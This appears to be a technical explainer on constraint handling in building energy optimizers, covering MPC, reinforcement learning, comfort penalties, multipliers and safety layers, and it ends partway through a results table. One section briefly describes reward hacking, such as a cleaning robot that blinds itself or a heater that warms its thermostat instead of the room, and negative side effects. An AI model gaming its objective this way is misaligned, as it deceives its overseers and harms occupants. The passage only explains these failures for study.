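# How deployed energy optimizers avoid harmful side effects outside their objective

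## Building control and what an energy target leaves out

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment keeps indoor air warm or cool enough, dry enough and fresh enough for the people inside. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) put the worldwide energy bill for HVAC at around $1 trillion a year and attribute about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions to HVAC. This expense and these emissions are why there is interest in energy optimizers, which are controllers that choose heating or cooling actions to minimize energy use or energy cost.

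An energy meter measures only energy use. If an optimizer lets a bedroom go cold, wears out a compressor by starting it forty times a day, or gives a classroom too little fresh air, the meter reading will be no higher than before and may be lower. Engineers have therefore had to write comfort, equipment wear and air quality into the controller by hand.

### From the thermostat to the central plant

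A room thermostat keeps the heat on while the measured temperature is below a target, called the setpoint. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller does the same job more smoothly by adjusting a valve or motor based on the current error, how much error has built up, and how fast the error is changing. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) write that PID is still the most widely used controller in industry because it is simple, cheap and robust.

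A large building contains many such loops. A boiler heats water and a chiller cools it. Pumps push the water to air-handling units, where fans blow a mixture of outdoor and recirculated air across hot or cold coils. Ducts carry that air to the rooms, and a damper near the end of each duct controls how much air a room gets. Cooling towers release the heat that the chillers have removed. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use a college building in British Columbia as their reference. Ten air-handling units serve its four storeys, and one of them supplies six classrooms and an office area.

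A supervisory controller gives all these loops their setpoints, conventionally by following a timetable and some rules. In one typical configuration from the same review, the air leaving the unit stays at 55 °F (13 °C) all year, while the room's heating setpoint is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 am to 10 pm and 60 °F (about 16 °C) overnight.

An energy optimizer usually takes over this upper job and leaves the lower loops alone. Khabbazi and colleagues found that arrangement in 39 of 52 tests in residential buildings and 109 of 154 in commercial ones. In the rest, the optimizer controlled valves, dampers or compressors directly, sometimes in place of the manufacturer's own logic. Replacing that logic may also remove any safety protection the manufacturer built into it.

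### Rules, plans and learned policies

BOPTEST, a shared set of simulated buildings on which researchers compare controllers, includes a house in Brussels with 192 m² of floor, a 15 kW heat pump and underfloor heating. A family of five leaves before 07:00 on weekdays and comes back at 20:00. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) uses this house for its experiments. In the version that *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes, the controller should keep the indoor temperature within a comfort band of 21 to 24 °C when the family is home and 15 to 30 °C when it is out. A heated floor warms up slowly, so on a January afternoon the controller has to choose how long before the family's return to start the heat pump.

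Rule-based control uses a fixed instruction, such as "raise the setpoint to 21 °C at 17:00", whatever the weather. An engineer who wants the family warm on the coldest evening of the year will choose an early start, which wastes energy on most other evenings. In large plants, the set of rules is called the sequence of operations. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a good one is hard to write because the best combination of setpoints changes with the weather, the load on the building and the condition of the machines.

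Model predictive control (MPC) calculates when to start heating instead of using a fixed hour. The controller uses a mathematical model of the house and a weather forecast. In Liebeskind and colleagues' version, it works out the cheapest heating plan for the next 24 hours that has the house warm by 20:00. It follows that plan for 15 minutes, measures the temperature, and plans again. The plan might start the heat pump at 18:30 on a mild day and at 15:00 in a hard frost. If the house warms more slowly than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the measured temperature and corrects for some of the error.

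A reinforcement learning (RL) program learns by trial and error instead of making a plan. It tries out heat-pump settings and receives a numerical reward after each step, which is higher for less energy use and fewer degrees of discomfort. From these rewards it builds a policy, a mapping from sensor readings and forecasts to heat-pump settings. It learns to start early in a frost because late starts earned low rewards. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each policy on 1.2 million quarter-hour steps, or about 34 years of operation. Training for that long in an occupied house would be impractical, and an untrained policy could damage real equipment. In every RL field study that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, researchers first trained the controller in a simulator.

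### One room, and energy as the only goal

The simplest useful model of a room, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also give, is a heat balance:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out}-T}{R} + Q_{heating} + Q_{free}$$

Here T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, C the heat the room stores per degree, and R the walls' resistance to heat flow. Q_heating is the heat from the HVAC equipment, and Q_free is the heat from people, appliances and the sun.

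Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and the room loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, stores 10 kilowatt-hours per degree, and gets 500 watts of heat from sources other than the heating. Holding 21 °C then takes 21 × 200 − 500 = 3,700 watts of heating. With the heating off, the room cools from 21 °C to about 14 °C in a day and keeps cooling towards 2.5 °C.

If an optimizer's only objective is to minimize energy, its best solution for the Brussels house is to leave the heating off all winter. The fan and the pump run only when the compressor runs, so switching the compressor off brings the energy figure to exactly zero, and any controller that heats the house scores worse. A more accurate model or longer training would not help, because the optimizer would only reach the same solution more reliably.

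In Luo and colleagues' system for commercial chiller plants, the reward is the negative of the plant's energy consumption, with no term for occupants' comfort. Maximizing that reward alone would mean turning the chillers off, even in August. A separate list of limits protects the occupants. The European standard EN 15251, quoted in *Comfort considerations in Net ZEBs*, makes a related point about buildings in general, stating that declaring a building's energy use without declaring its indoor conditions "makes no sense".

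### What designers add

The list that designers attach to the energy goal differs from building to building, but most of the entries fall under a few headings.

- Comfort bands, usually wider at night or when the building is empty.
- Fresh air. Bringing in less outdoor air is an easy way to save heat. With 0 °C outside and 21 °C indoors, a mixture with 30% outdoor air reaches the heating coil at 14.7 °C, and one with 10% reaches it at 18.9 °C. Only a minimum airflow or a ceiling on carbon dioxide stands in the way of the cheaper mixture.
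- Humidity. A cooling coil also takes water vapour out of the air, so a room can be at the right temperature and still be damp.
- Minimum run times. At one of Luo and colleagues' plants the chillers were not to turn on and off more than once every two hours. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) took another route and put a price on compressor wear inside the reward.
- Flow and temperature ranges for the machinery. One of the chiller plants accepted chilled-water setpoints from 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C) and condenser-water flows from 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute.
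- Safety interlocks, which block a dangerous command whoever sends it. A chiller that refuses to start until water is flowing through it is a standard case. In Luo and colleagues' trials the building management system, the software that runs the plant day to day, checked each command from the optimizer and could change it before passing it on.

Unlike everything else on the list, an interlock works outside the optimizer and does not depend on the optimizer's model being right. The other entries are part of the optimization, either as limits the controller may not cross or as penalties in its objective. In the MPC field studies that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, equipment limits were mostly strict, while many studies treated indoor temperature limits as penalties because a strict limit can leave the calculation with no solution. If the house is at 19 °C when the family walks in, for example,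 no plan can satisfy a strict 21 °C minimum.

### Measuring discomfort

Once there is a comfort band, researchers need a number for how badly a controller misses it. The usual one is the Kelvin-hour (Kh): degrees outside the band multiplied by hours spent there. (One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius.) For a time step of length Δt,

$$\text{violation} = \max(0,\; T_{low}-T,\; T-T_{high}) \times \Delta t$$

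and the steps add up. Say the family comes home to 19 °C, the house stays there for half an hour, spends the next hour at 20 °C, and then reaches 21 °C. The evening costs 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 Kh.

Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, prefer this measure to the violation rate, the share of time outside the band, because the rate counts shallow and deep dips equally. But Kelvin-hours don't distinguish a short, deep dip from a long, shallow one. Half an hour at 17 °C also comes to 2 Kh, as do eight hours at 20.75 °C, which hardly anyone would notice. BOPTEST's official measure, defined in IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, also hides differences between rooms because it takes the mean over all zones of the building. A flat with one very cold bedroom (10 Kh) and four rooms that stay within the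 band scores 2 Kh per zone.

The other common measure is the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD), which ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025) defines. It estimates what share of a group would find a room too hot or too cold. It is calculated from the predicted mean vote (PMV), an estimate of how the group would rate the conditions on a scale from cold to hot, based on air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. PPD reflects comfort better than a thermometer reading does, and a low value is decent evidence about a group, though weak evidence about any one person in it. But a controller rarely knows what people are wearing, and the predictions are rough. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* checked PMV against the largest database of its kind and found that it predicted people's reported thermal sensation correctly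 only 34% of the time.

### Side effects, and three ways a harm gets through

AI safety researchers call the problem with the energy-only room a negative side effect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective doesn't account for the vase. By writing an objective about only one task in a large environment, the designer implicitly expressed indifference to the rest of that environment. A penalty for broken vases would not prevent short-circuited sockets or damaged walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every such disruption.

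They distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent meets the letter of the objective by a trick, like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. A heating controller would be hacking its reward if it warmed the thermostat instead of the room, and causing a side effect if it kept the room at 21 °C but wrecked the compressor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that side effects can occur even when the objective is legitimate and matches what the user wants, which is true of saving energy.

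In a building, a side effect is a change that matters to someone but is not represented in the optimizer's objective, including its limits and penalties. Strictly speaking, cold therefore stops being a side effect once the designer adds a comfort band. People can still end up cold, and it helps to distinguish three cases.

- A listed limit is broken. The band says 21 °C and the room falls to 19 °C. The sensors record it, Kelvin-hours measure it, and engineers know roughly what to try: a better model, a heavier penalty, a safety margin.
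- A listed limit is badly chosen. At noon on a weekday the Brussels house may sit at 16 °C, which is fine for an empty house and miserable for a child at home with flu. The log shows zero Kelvin-hours. Limits can also be too strict: Luo and colleagues sometimes found that their list left the controller no permitted action at all.
- Nobody listed the harm. If the reward covers energy and comfort only, compressor wear has no number anywhere in the system. It comes to light through a repair bill, a complaint, or an engineer who happens to look.

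Harms move between these cases as designers learn about them. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* adds a penalty for wear, a harm the objective had left out. The open question is then whether that penalty has the right weight.

Luo and colleagues' experience with a chiller plant is the best evidence that the list is hard to complete, because a chiller plant is about as well understood as an environment gets. Their controller chose 12 settings using 50 sensor readings. Facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation was wrong, but they found it very difficult to write down all the limits beforehand, which nobody had asked them to do before. The list ran to 59 limits on commands and 24 on sensor readings, and it still needed revision after the controller went live.

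### How little of the research reaches real buildings

Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for HVAC. Of these, 104 (about 4%) report field tests, 206 in total. Ninety of the 104 papers tested MPC and 16 tested RL, including two that tested both. The field tests include 45 run in laboratories, and the other 161 took place in houses, offices, schools and other buildings in use. The count covers only peer-reviewed work, so it misses commercial deployments that operators never wrote up for a journal or conference.

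The shortage of field work is a bigger problem for side effects than for energy savings. A simulation can show that a controller broke a limit, and a careful reader of the results may notice that a limit was badly chosen. But a simulation can reveal a harm that no limit covers only if it models the relevant quantity. The one-room equation above has no term for humidity, carbon dioxide or compressor wear, so a controller could leave the room damp and stuffy and wear out the compressor, and the results would still show 21 °C and a low bill.

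## What hard, soft and average constraints guarantee in theory

A designer who has chosen a comfort band still has to decide how it enters the optimization. Liebeskind and colleagues write out the two basic options for the Brussels house. Let ℓ_k be the energy that the heat pump uses in time step k, and let c_k be the number of degrees by which the room lies outside the band. The hard formulation minimizes energy subject to no violation at all:

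$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_k = 0 \;\text{ for every } k$$

The soft formulation adds the violation to the objective at a price w:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\ell_k + w\,c_k\big)\Big], \qquad w > 0$$

E denotes an average over the weather and everything else the controller cannot influence. Under the hard constraint, no energy saving justifies a violation of even a tenth of a degree. Under the soft constraint, a degree outside the band adds a penalty of w per step, and the optimizer accepts the violation whenever the energy needed to avoid it exceeds that penalty.

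In MPC, both versions apply to the temperature the model predicts, so a hard limit of 21 °C holds in the real room only as far as the model and forecasts are accurate.

### When no plan satisfies the limit

Control engineers call a problem infeasible when its limits rule out every plan, as a strict 21 °C minimum does in a house that is already at 19 °C. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, explain that the solver then returns nothing and the plant runs on without feedback from the controller. Even without a design mistake, an unexpected disturbance or a model error can push the building into a state from which it cannot meet the limit.

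In *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, Afonso and Galvão distinguish physical limits, such as a valve that can't open beyond 100%, from operating limits, which people choose and which are usually tighter. Physical limits cannot be relaxed, so when one conflicts with a comfort band, which is an operating limit, the band has to be relaxed.

A longer planning horizon sometimes helps, since a plan that starts at 15:00 can succeed where one that starts at 19:00 fails. But it takes more computation, and it doesn't help if the heater is too small for the weather. Another remedy is to suspend the temperature limit for as short a time as possible. The controller first solves the problem without the limit and finds when the room enters the band and stays there. It then moves the start of enforcement one step earlier at a time until no solution exists, and uses the last plan that worked. This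 returns the room to the band as early as possible but doesn't limit how cold it gets before then. Scokaert and Rawlings (1999), whose work Afonso and Galvão summarize, therefore minimized the duration of the violation first and its depth second.

MPC designers more often use slack variables. A slack variable s_j is an extra quantity, zero or positive, that stretches the band at step j of the plan:

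$$T_{low} - s_j \;\le\; T_j \;\le\; T_{high} + s_j, \qquad s_j \ge 0$$

The optimizer chooses the slack s_j along with the heating, and the objective penalizes slack. For the house at 19 °C, the optimizer chooses a slack of 2 K in the first step and less later. A plan always exists because the slack can be as large as necessary.

In *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014) explain that softening constraints in the standard way loses the usual proof that the controlled system is stable, meaning that it settles at its target. They propose a restricted form of softening that keeps a stability proof. The loss matters most for systems that are unstable without control. A heated room drifts to a steady temperature if the heating and weather stay constant, and Zeilinger and colleagues cite an earlier stability proof for systems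 of that kind with hard limits on the inputs and soft limits on the outputs.

### Linear and quadratic penalties

How the objective penalizes slack matters a good deal. Suppose a room needs 2 K of heating to reach its temperature band, and each kelvin takes 1 unit of energy. If the optimizer supplies u kelvins, the slack is the shortfall, s = 2 − u.

With a linear penalty, the total cost is

$$u + w(2-u) = 2w + (1-w)\,u$$

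If w is below 1, every kelvin of heating adds to the cost, so the best choice is no heating. If w is above 1, every kelvin reduces the cost, so the best choice is the full 2 K, whether w is 2 or 200. If w is exactly 1, all choices are equally good.

With a quadratic penalty the total is u + ws². Heating one kelvin more costs 1 and reduces the penalty by 2ws, and the two balance at

$$s = \frac{1}{2w}$$

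The optimizer doesn't heat if the weight w is below 1/4. A weight of 10 leaves a shortfall of 0.05 K, and a weight of 100 leaves 0.005 K. The shortfall never reaches zero because the marginal penalty approaches zero as the shortfall shrinks, while the price of heating stays at 1.

Now cap the heater at 1.5 K.

| Formulation | Heater can supply 2 K | Heater capped at 1.5 K |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2 K of heating, no shortfall | no solution |
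| Linear penalty, w below 1 | no heating, shortfall 2 K | no heating, shortfall 2 K |
| Linear penalty, w above 1 | 2 K of heating, no shortfall | 1.5 K of heating, shortfall 0.5 K |
| Quadratic penalty, w = 0.5 | 1 K of heating, shortfall 1 K | 1 K of heating, shortfall 1 K |
| Quadratic penalty, w = 10 | 1.95 K of heating, shortfall 0.05 K | 1.5 K of heating, shortfall 0.5 K |

The linear penalty with a weight above 1 is attractive because it gives the same answer as the hard limit when the hard limit has one, and the smallest possible shortfall when it doesn't. Optimization theorists call such a penalty exact. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is the standard reference for its use in MPC. The theorem, as Wu and Braatz state it, requires that the hard problem have a solution and that the weight exceed its largest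 Lagrange multiplier. A limit's multiplier is the increase in the minimized objective when that limit is tightened by one unit, which is 1 in the example. A quadratic penalty would need an infinite weight to match the hard limit's answer.

But nobody knows the multipliers beforehand, and they change with the state of the building. The room from the earlier heat balance stores 10 kWh per degree and loses 200 W per degree. One more kilowatt-hour of heat makes it 0.1 K warmer. If the room is below the band and the family will be home for another τ hours, that kilowatt-hour avoids roughly 0.1τ Kh of violation. With a penalty of w kilowatt-hours per Kh, heating is worthwhile only if τ is more than 10/w hours. With w = 5, the optimizer turns the heating off two hours before the family leaves and lets the room fall about 0.7 K below the band (at 0 °C outside, and ignoring whatever the leftover heat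 saves the next day). If somebody drops in for an hour, it doesn't heat the room at all. To make the penalty act like a hard limit until the last quarter of an hour, the designer would have to set w above 40.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski gave a method for computing a safe weight by solving a series of linear programs, but Wu and Braatz consider it complicated and suggest tuning the weight like any other. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that if the weight is too large, the solver can no longer numerically distinguish changes in the original objective. The controller would then protect comfort without reducing energy use. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* also gives an example in which a large linear term does harm.

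Quadratic penalties are still popular, and Shi and Jones use one in their building controller. They penalize deep violations disproportionately. Four hours at 1 K below the band and one hour at 4 K below it both total 4 Kh, but the quadratic penalty is 4 units for the first and 16 for the second. Zeilinger and colleagues combine linear and quadratic terms, which keeps the exactness of the linear penalty. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) uses the same combination.

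### Average limits and the Lagrange multiplier

An RL policy doesn't draw up a plan, so there is no list of future temperatures on which to place limits. The usual substitute is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy maximizes its expected reward while an expected total of violations stays within an allowance d:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma_c^{\,k}\, c_k\Big] \le d$$

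Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected reward (in a building, the negative of the energy used), and γ_c is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later violations less weight.

Algorithms usually solve this by turning the limit back into a price. They maximize J_r − λ(J_c − d), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and they adjust λ as training goes on. In Liebeskind and colleagues' version, a second neural network estimates the total violation Ĵ_c, and the update is

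$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{max}\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises by a step size η times the amount by which violations exceed the allowance, and falls when violations are below the allowance. The clip keeps λ between zero and a maximum. With η = 0.5, an allowance of 2 Kh and estimated violations of 8, 4 and 1 Kh on three successive updates, λ goes from 0 to 3, then to 4, then back to 3.5. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, so that the policy can adapt to each value of λ before it changes again.

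If the allowance is zero, the same three violations raise λ to 4, 6 and 6.5. Violation is never negative, so Ĵ_c − d is never negative either (apart from estimation error), and λ can only rise or stay the same. It would stop rising if the policy eliminated all violation. No policy can do that in the Brussels house, because an episode may start outside the band and the house has no cooling. In all ten of Liebeskind and colleagues' training runs, λ ended at the maximum they had set, 100.

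So the "hard" version of the learner was a soft one whose maximum penalty weight somebody had chosen. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this choice explicit for a set of robot-navigation and movement tasks. It tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the ceiling at the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return with no penalty. This is a sensible engineering rule, but it sets how much performance the designer will give up for safety, a trade-off that a hard constraint was supposed to rule out.

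With a positive allowance, the multiplier can settle, provided that some policy can meet the limit with room to spare. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) makes this assumption, known as Slater's condition. Even then, the multiplier may cycle instead of settling. Suppose the earlier room that needs 2 K is allowed an average shortfall of 0.5 K, and η is 0.1. At λ = 0.97 heating isn't worth its cost, so the shortfall is 2 K and λ rises to 1.12. Full heating is now best, so the shortfall is zero and λ falls to 1.07, then 1.02, then 0.97, where the heating goes off again. The shortfall averages exactly 0.5 K over the four rounds, but no single round has that shortfall, and if training stops at λ = 0.97, the finished policy never heats.

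*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as a general problem. Some constrained tasks have no equivalent weighted reward, and methods that adjust a multiplier need not converge to the best policy. The paper's remedy is to make the multiplier one of the policy's inputs, so that behaviour over time can satisfy the limit even though no fixed weight would achieve this. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien give a small example of the same failure in *Position* (2025). The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level ε. Any weight below 1 on sin x gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, while any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is far lower than the limit requires. A plain multiplier update doesn't converge on this problem either, but a damped one (a PI controller, which uses the first two terms of PID) found the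 right answer for every value of ε they tested.

### Cold hours within the allowance

Suppose the allowance is 2 Kh a week, ignoring the discount. A total in Kelvin-hours doesn't distinguish shallow dips from deep ones. Because the limit also applies to an average, a policy can keep the house warm enough for nine weeks, then leave it 5 K too cold for four hours during a cold snap in the tenth. That policy averages 2 Kh a week, so it satisfies the CMDP's constraint.

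The discount loosens the limit further. Liebeskind and colleagues use γ_c = 0.99 per quarter-hour step, so the formula gives a violation one day after the start 38% of the weight of one at the start, and a violation one week after the start about 0.1%.

A zero allowance is the exception. When no violation can be negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero at every step. But zero is often impossible, as in the Brussels house. Liebeskind and colleagues note that a positive allowance would let the multiplier settle but would replace the requirement at every step with a different specification. Shi and Jones adopt that specification, using Kelvin-hour budgets that the user sets.

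Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, try to restore protection at each state. A single multiplier gives the safety constraint the same weight in every state, which they say usually makes the policy too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is a lot. They train a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. In a house, such a network could heavily penalize switching off the heating at 17:00 in a frost, but barely penalize doing so on a mild afternoon.

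Networks that set a Lagrange multiplier for each state are hard to train. The multiplier lags behind the policy, so it overshoots, and a correction for one state spills over into neighbouring states that didn't need it. Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to violations, and they train the network towards a calculated target multiplier. They prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the process settles on is feasible and optimal. But the derivation assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current multipliers, which neural-network training does only approximately. It also assumes that some policy avoids all violations from every starting state, so it doesn't cover a house that may start at 19 °C.

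### Chance constraints

Stochastic MPC accepts that forecasts are wrong and limits how often the room may leave the band. A typical chance constraint is

$$P(T_k \ge 21) \ge 0.95$$

To keep the room at or above 21 °C with 95% probability, the controller plans for a slightly warmer room. If its prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 K, it needs a margin of 1.64 × 0.5, or about 0.8 K, so it aims for 21.8 °C. The guarantee depends on that error distribution being accurate. If the true standard deviation is 1 K, the same margin lets the room fall below 21 °C about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

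The limit above also applies to each step separately. A day has 96 quarter-hours, so 5% of them is 72 minutes. If errors were independent from step to step, fewer than one day in a hundred would pass without a violation. In real buildings, bad forecasts tend to stay bad for hours, so violations cluster in a few cold evenings. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* uses a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability of violating any of several limits. This guarantee is stronger, but it still doesn't restrict how cold the room gets on a bad day.

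Shi and Jones looked for stochastic methods that do limit severity. The two closest methods they found assume that the building's dynamics are linear and never change, and that disturbances are independent and always follow the same distribution. Shi and Jones consider these assumptions hard to maintain in buildings, where occupants, unmeasured heat and persistent forecast errors break them. Chance constraints can also be infeasible, and *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* softens them with an exact penalty.

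RL can target a chance constraint by adding a penalty to the reward. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a penalty weight large enough to guarantee that the constraint holds. The weight is inversely proportional to the permitted probability of failure, so cutting that probability from 10% to 1% makes the weight ten times as large. As with exact penalties in MPC, the formula contains quantities that the designer doesn't know before solving the problem, in this case differences between achievable rewards.

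### Checking actions before they reach the equipment

The methods so far affect which commands the optimizer chooses. A safety layer checks each command before it reaches the equipment, without changing the optimizer. If a command is outside a permitted set, the layer replaces it with the nearest permitted one, a step called projection.

The layer's guarantee depends on whether a limit applies to an action or an observation. An action constraint limits the command itself, such as by keeping a chilled-water setpoint between 40 and 52 °F. The layer can always enforce this kind of limit without a model of the building. An observation constraint limits what a sensor will read later, such as a room temperature. To enforce it, the layer has to predict the reading, so enforcement is subject to prediction errors. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller, for example, discarded actions whose predicted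 readings broke a limit.

*Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety layer for home air conditioning. The layer uses a fitted thermal model of a house to calculate the indoor temperature at which the house would eventually settle for each level of cooling. It permits only levels that are within the machine's capacity and would bring the house to a temperature inside the comfort band. When the policy proposes any other level, the layer replaces it with the nearest permitted one, and the policy loses reward in proportion to the distance between the two, so it gradually learns to propose permitted levels.

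Huo and colleagues describe the result as a strict guarantee, but it covers only the temperature at which the room settles, not the temperatures before that. With the heated room at 0 °C outside, the same rule would let the layer approve a heating power of 3,900 W, because the room would eventually settle at 22 °C. Starting from 19 °C, however, the room would take about 55 hours to reach 21 °C. Huo and colleagues also used the same thermal parameters in the layer and in the simulated house that tested it, so the layer's model was correct by construction. They considered only summer days with the air conditioning always on.

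A control barrier function is a way to keep a system inside its limits during the whole journey. The designer defines a margin h that is positive inside the limits and negative outside, such as h = T − 21, and the filter permits only those actions for which

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

With γ = 0.1, a room at 22 °C can cool no lower than 21.9 °C in the next step, and a room at 21.1 °C no lower than 21.09 °C. The temperature can therefore approach the edge of the band but never cross it. This guarantee requires that the temperature starts inside the band, that the model predicts the next step correctly (or the designer has added a margin for its errors), and that the equipment can perform at least one permitted action at every point in the safe set.

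In heating, the equipment condition is the main concern. If the heater can deliver only 3,000 W, the room drifts towards 17.5 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and near 21 °C no action passes the test. Warming the house to 23 °C before the cold arrives would keep it above 21 °C for nearly 23 hours. But the filter could detect the need for this only with a margin that includes the weather forecast and the heat stored in the building. The margin h = T − 21 includes neither, and finding a valid h takes most of the effort in a real building.

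### Whether comfort should have a price

Ramirez and colleagues make the general case for hard limits in machine learning. A limit of 21 °C applies directly to the temperature people care about, and anyone with a thermometer can check it. A weight of 0.4 can't be interpreted until someone runs the controller and looks at the results. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas lowering the limit to 19 °C is visibly a relaxation.

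They also argue that finding a good weight wastes effort. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none landed within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. The classifier reached 84% accuracy that way, against 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues admit that a finer search might have found a working weight, so the test is better evidence that penalty weights are inconvenient than that they cannot work. Building control has the same inconvenience. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies in which researchers chose the weights in 68 reward structures by trial.

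Someone who prefers penalties can answer that a hard limit also implies a penalty, and that its size varies erratically. In the room above, holding 21 °C through the last quarter of an hour takes up to 40 kWh per Kh of shortfall avoided, and few households would agree to that if they saw the figure. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be sharper than the problem justifies. Comfort seems to be such a quantity. People barely notice a drop from 21.0 °C to 20.9 °C, and a soft constraint penalizes it in proportion. Preventing pipes from freezing is different because it has a clear threshold.

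Under hard limits, a household can handle exceptions that somebody foresees by explicitly widening the band or shortening the occupied hours. This doesn't help when the limits can't be met. The argument for soft limits is stronger there, because a controller still has to do something when the house is at 19 °C. Liebeskind and colleagues found that both of their "hard" controllers had to fall back on a large weight for this reason. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* recommends softening limits on performance where possible, because hard ones can make a controller unstable, but notes that designers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error.

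Ramirez and colleagues' complaint about accountability applies only partly to building control. They object to objectives that penalize a whole quantity and omit its required level, but they exempt classical penalties, which apply only beyond that level. Most comfort penalties in building control are exempt because c_k includes the comfort band, so anyone can compare the log with it. However, a penalty weight doesn't specify how many Kelvin-hours outside the band the designer is willing to tolerate.

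Afonso and Galvão describe a compromise that ranks the limits and relaxes the lowest-ranked ones first. In a house, frost protection might come first, fresh air second and the evening comfort band last. If the designer implements the ranking with weights, they must be far enough apart to preserve it. Wu and Braatz's formulation penalizes violations of every limit, including those on the equipment. They warn that it can then satisfy a comfort limit by breaking a physical one. For the room with the capped heater, such a plan would require 2 K of heating when the heater can supply only 1.5 K. Wu and Braatz avoid this by giving the physical limits much larger weights.

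## Simulation experiments on comfort as a limit or as a cost

Most comparisons of MPC and RL use only one formulation for each method, so they cannot show how much it matters whether comfort is a constraint or a penalty. If MPC has a comfort constraint and RL has a weighted penalty, a difference in energy use may come from the algorithm or from the treatment of comfort. The size of the difference between MPC and RL also varies across the studies that Liebeskind and colleagues list. In one, RL achieved on average 62% of MPC's cost saving. In another, RL saved 7.1% of energy over a simulated year, while several versions of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4%. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore ran three algorithms on the same simulated house, each with comfort as a soft constraint and as a hard one.

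### The Brussels house as a test bench

BOPTEST suits such comparisons because it gives every controller the same building, the same year of weather and the same family. For the Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues centred the comfort band on 22.5 °C but varied its width from one test period to the next. The band extended 0.5 to 3 K either side of the centre when the family was home, and 3 to 10 K when they were out. The times at which the band changed also shifted by up to an hour from day to day.

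One of the three algorithms was MPC, which planned 24 hours ahead. The other two, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), were RL algorithms. DDPG learns a single best action for each situation and explores by adding random noise to it. SAC learns a probability for every action and is also rewarded for varying its choices.

In soft form, each algorithm ran at twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2. In hard form, MPC used a weight of 1,000, large enough to act as an exact penalty, and the learners used a Lagrange multiplier capped at 100. Liebeskind and colleagues also trained soft learners at a fixed weight of 100, which helps separate the effect of the multiplier from that of a large weight.

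They tuned the learners with 128 trials for each algorithm and weight, then trained each chosen configuration five times from different random starting points. The results are averages over three non-summer fortnights that were not used for training or tuning. For comparison, a conventional controller used no forecasts and had a setpoint 0.2 K above the lower edge of the band.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Violation (Kh) |
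|---|---|---|
| Conventional baseline | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| Soft MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
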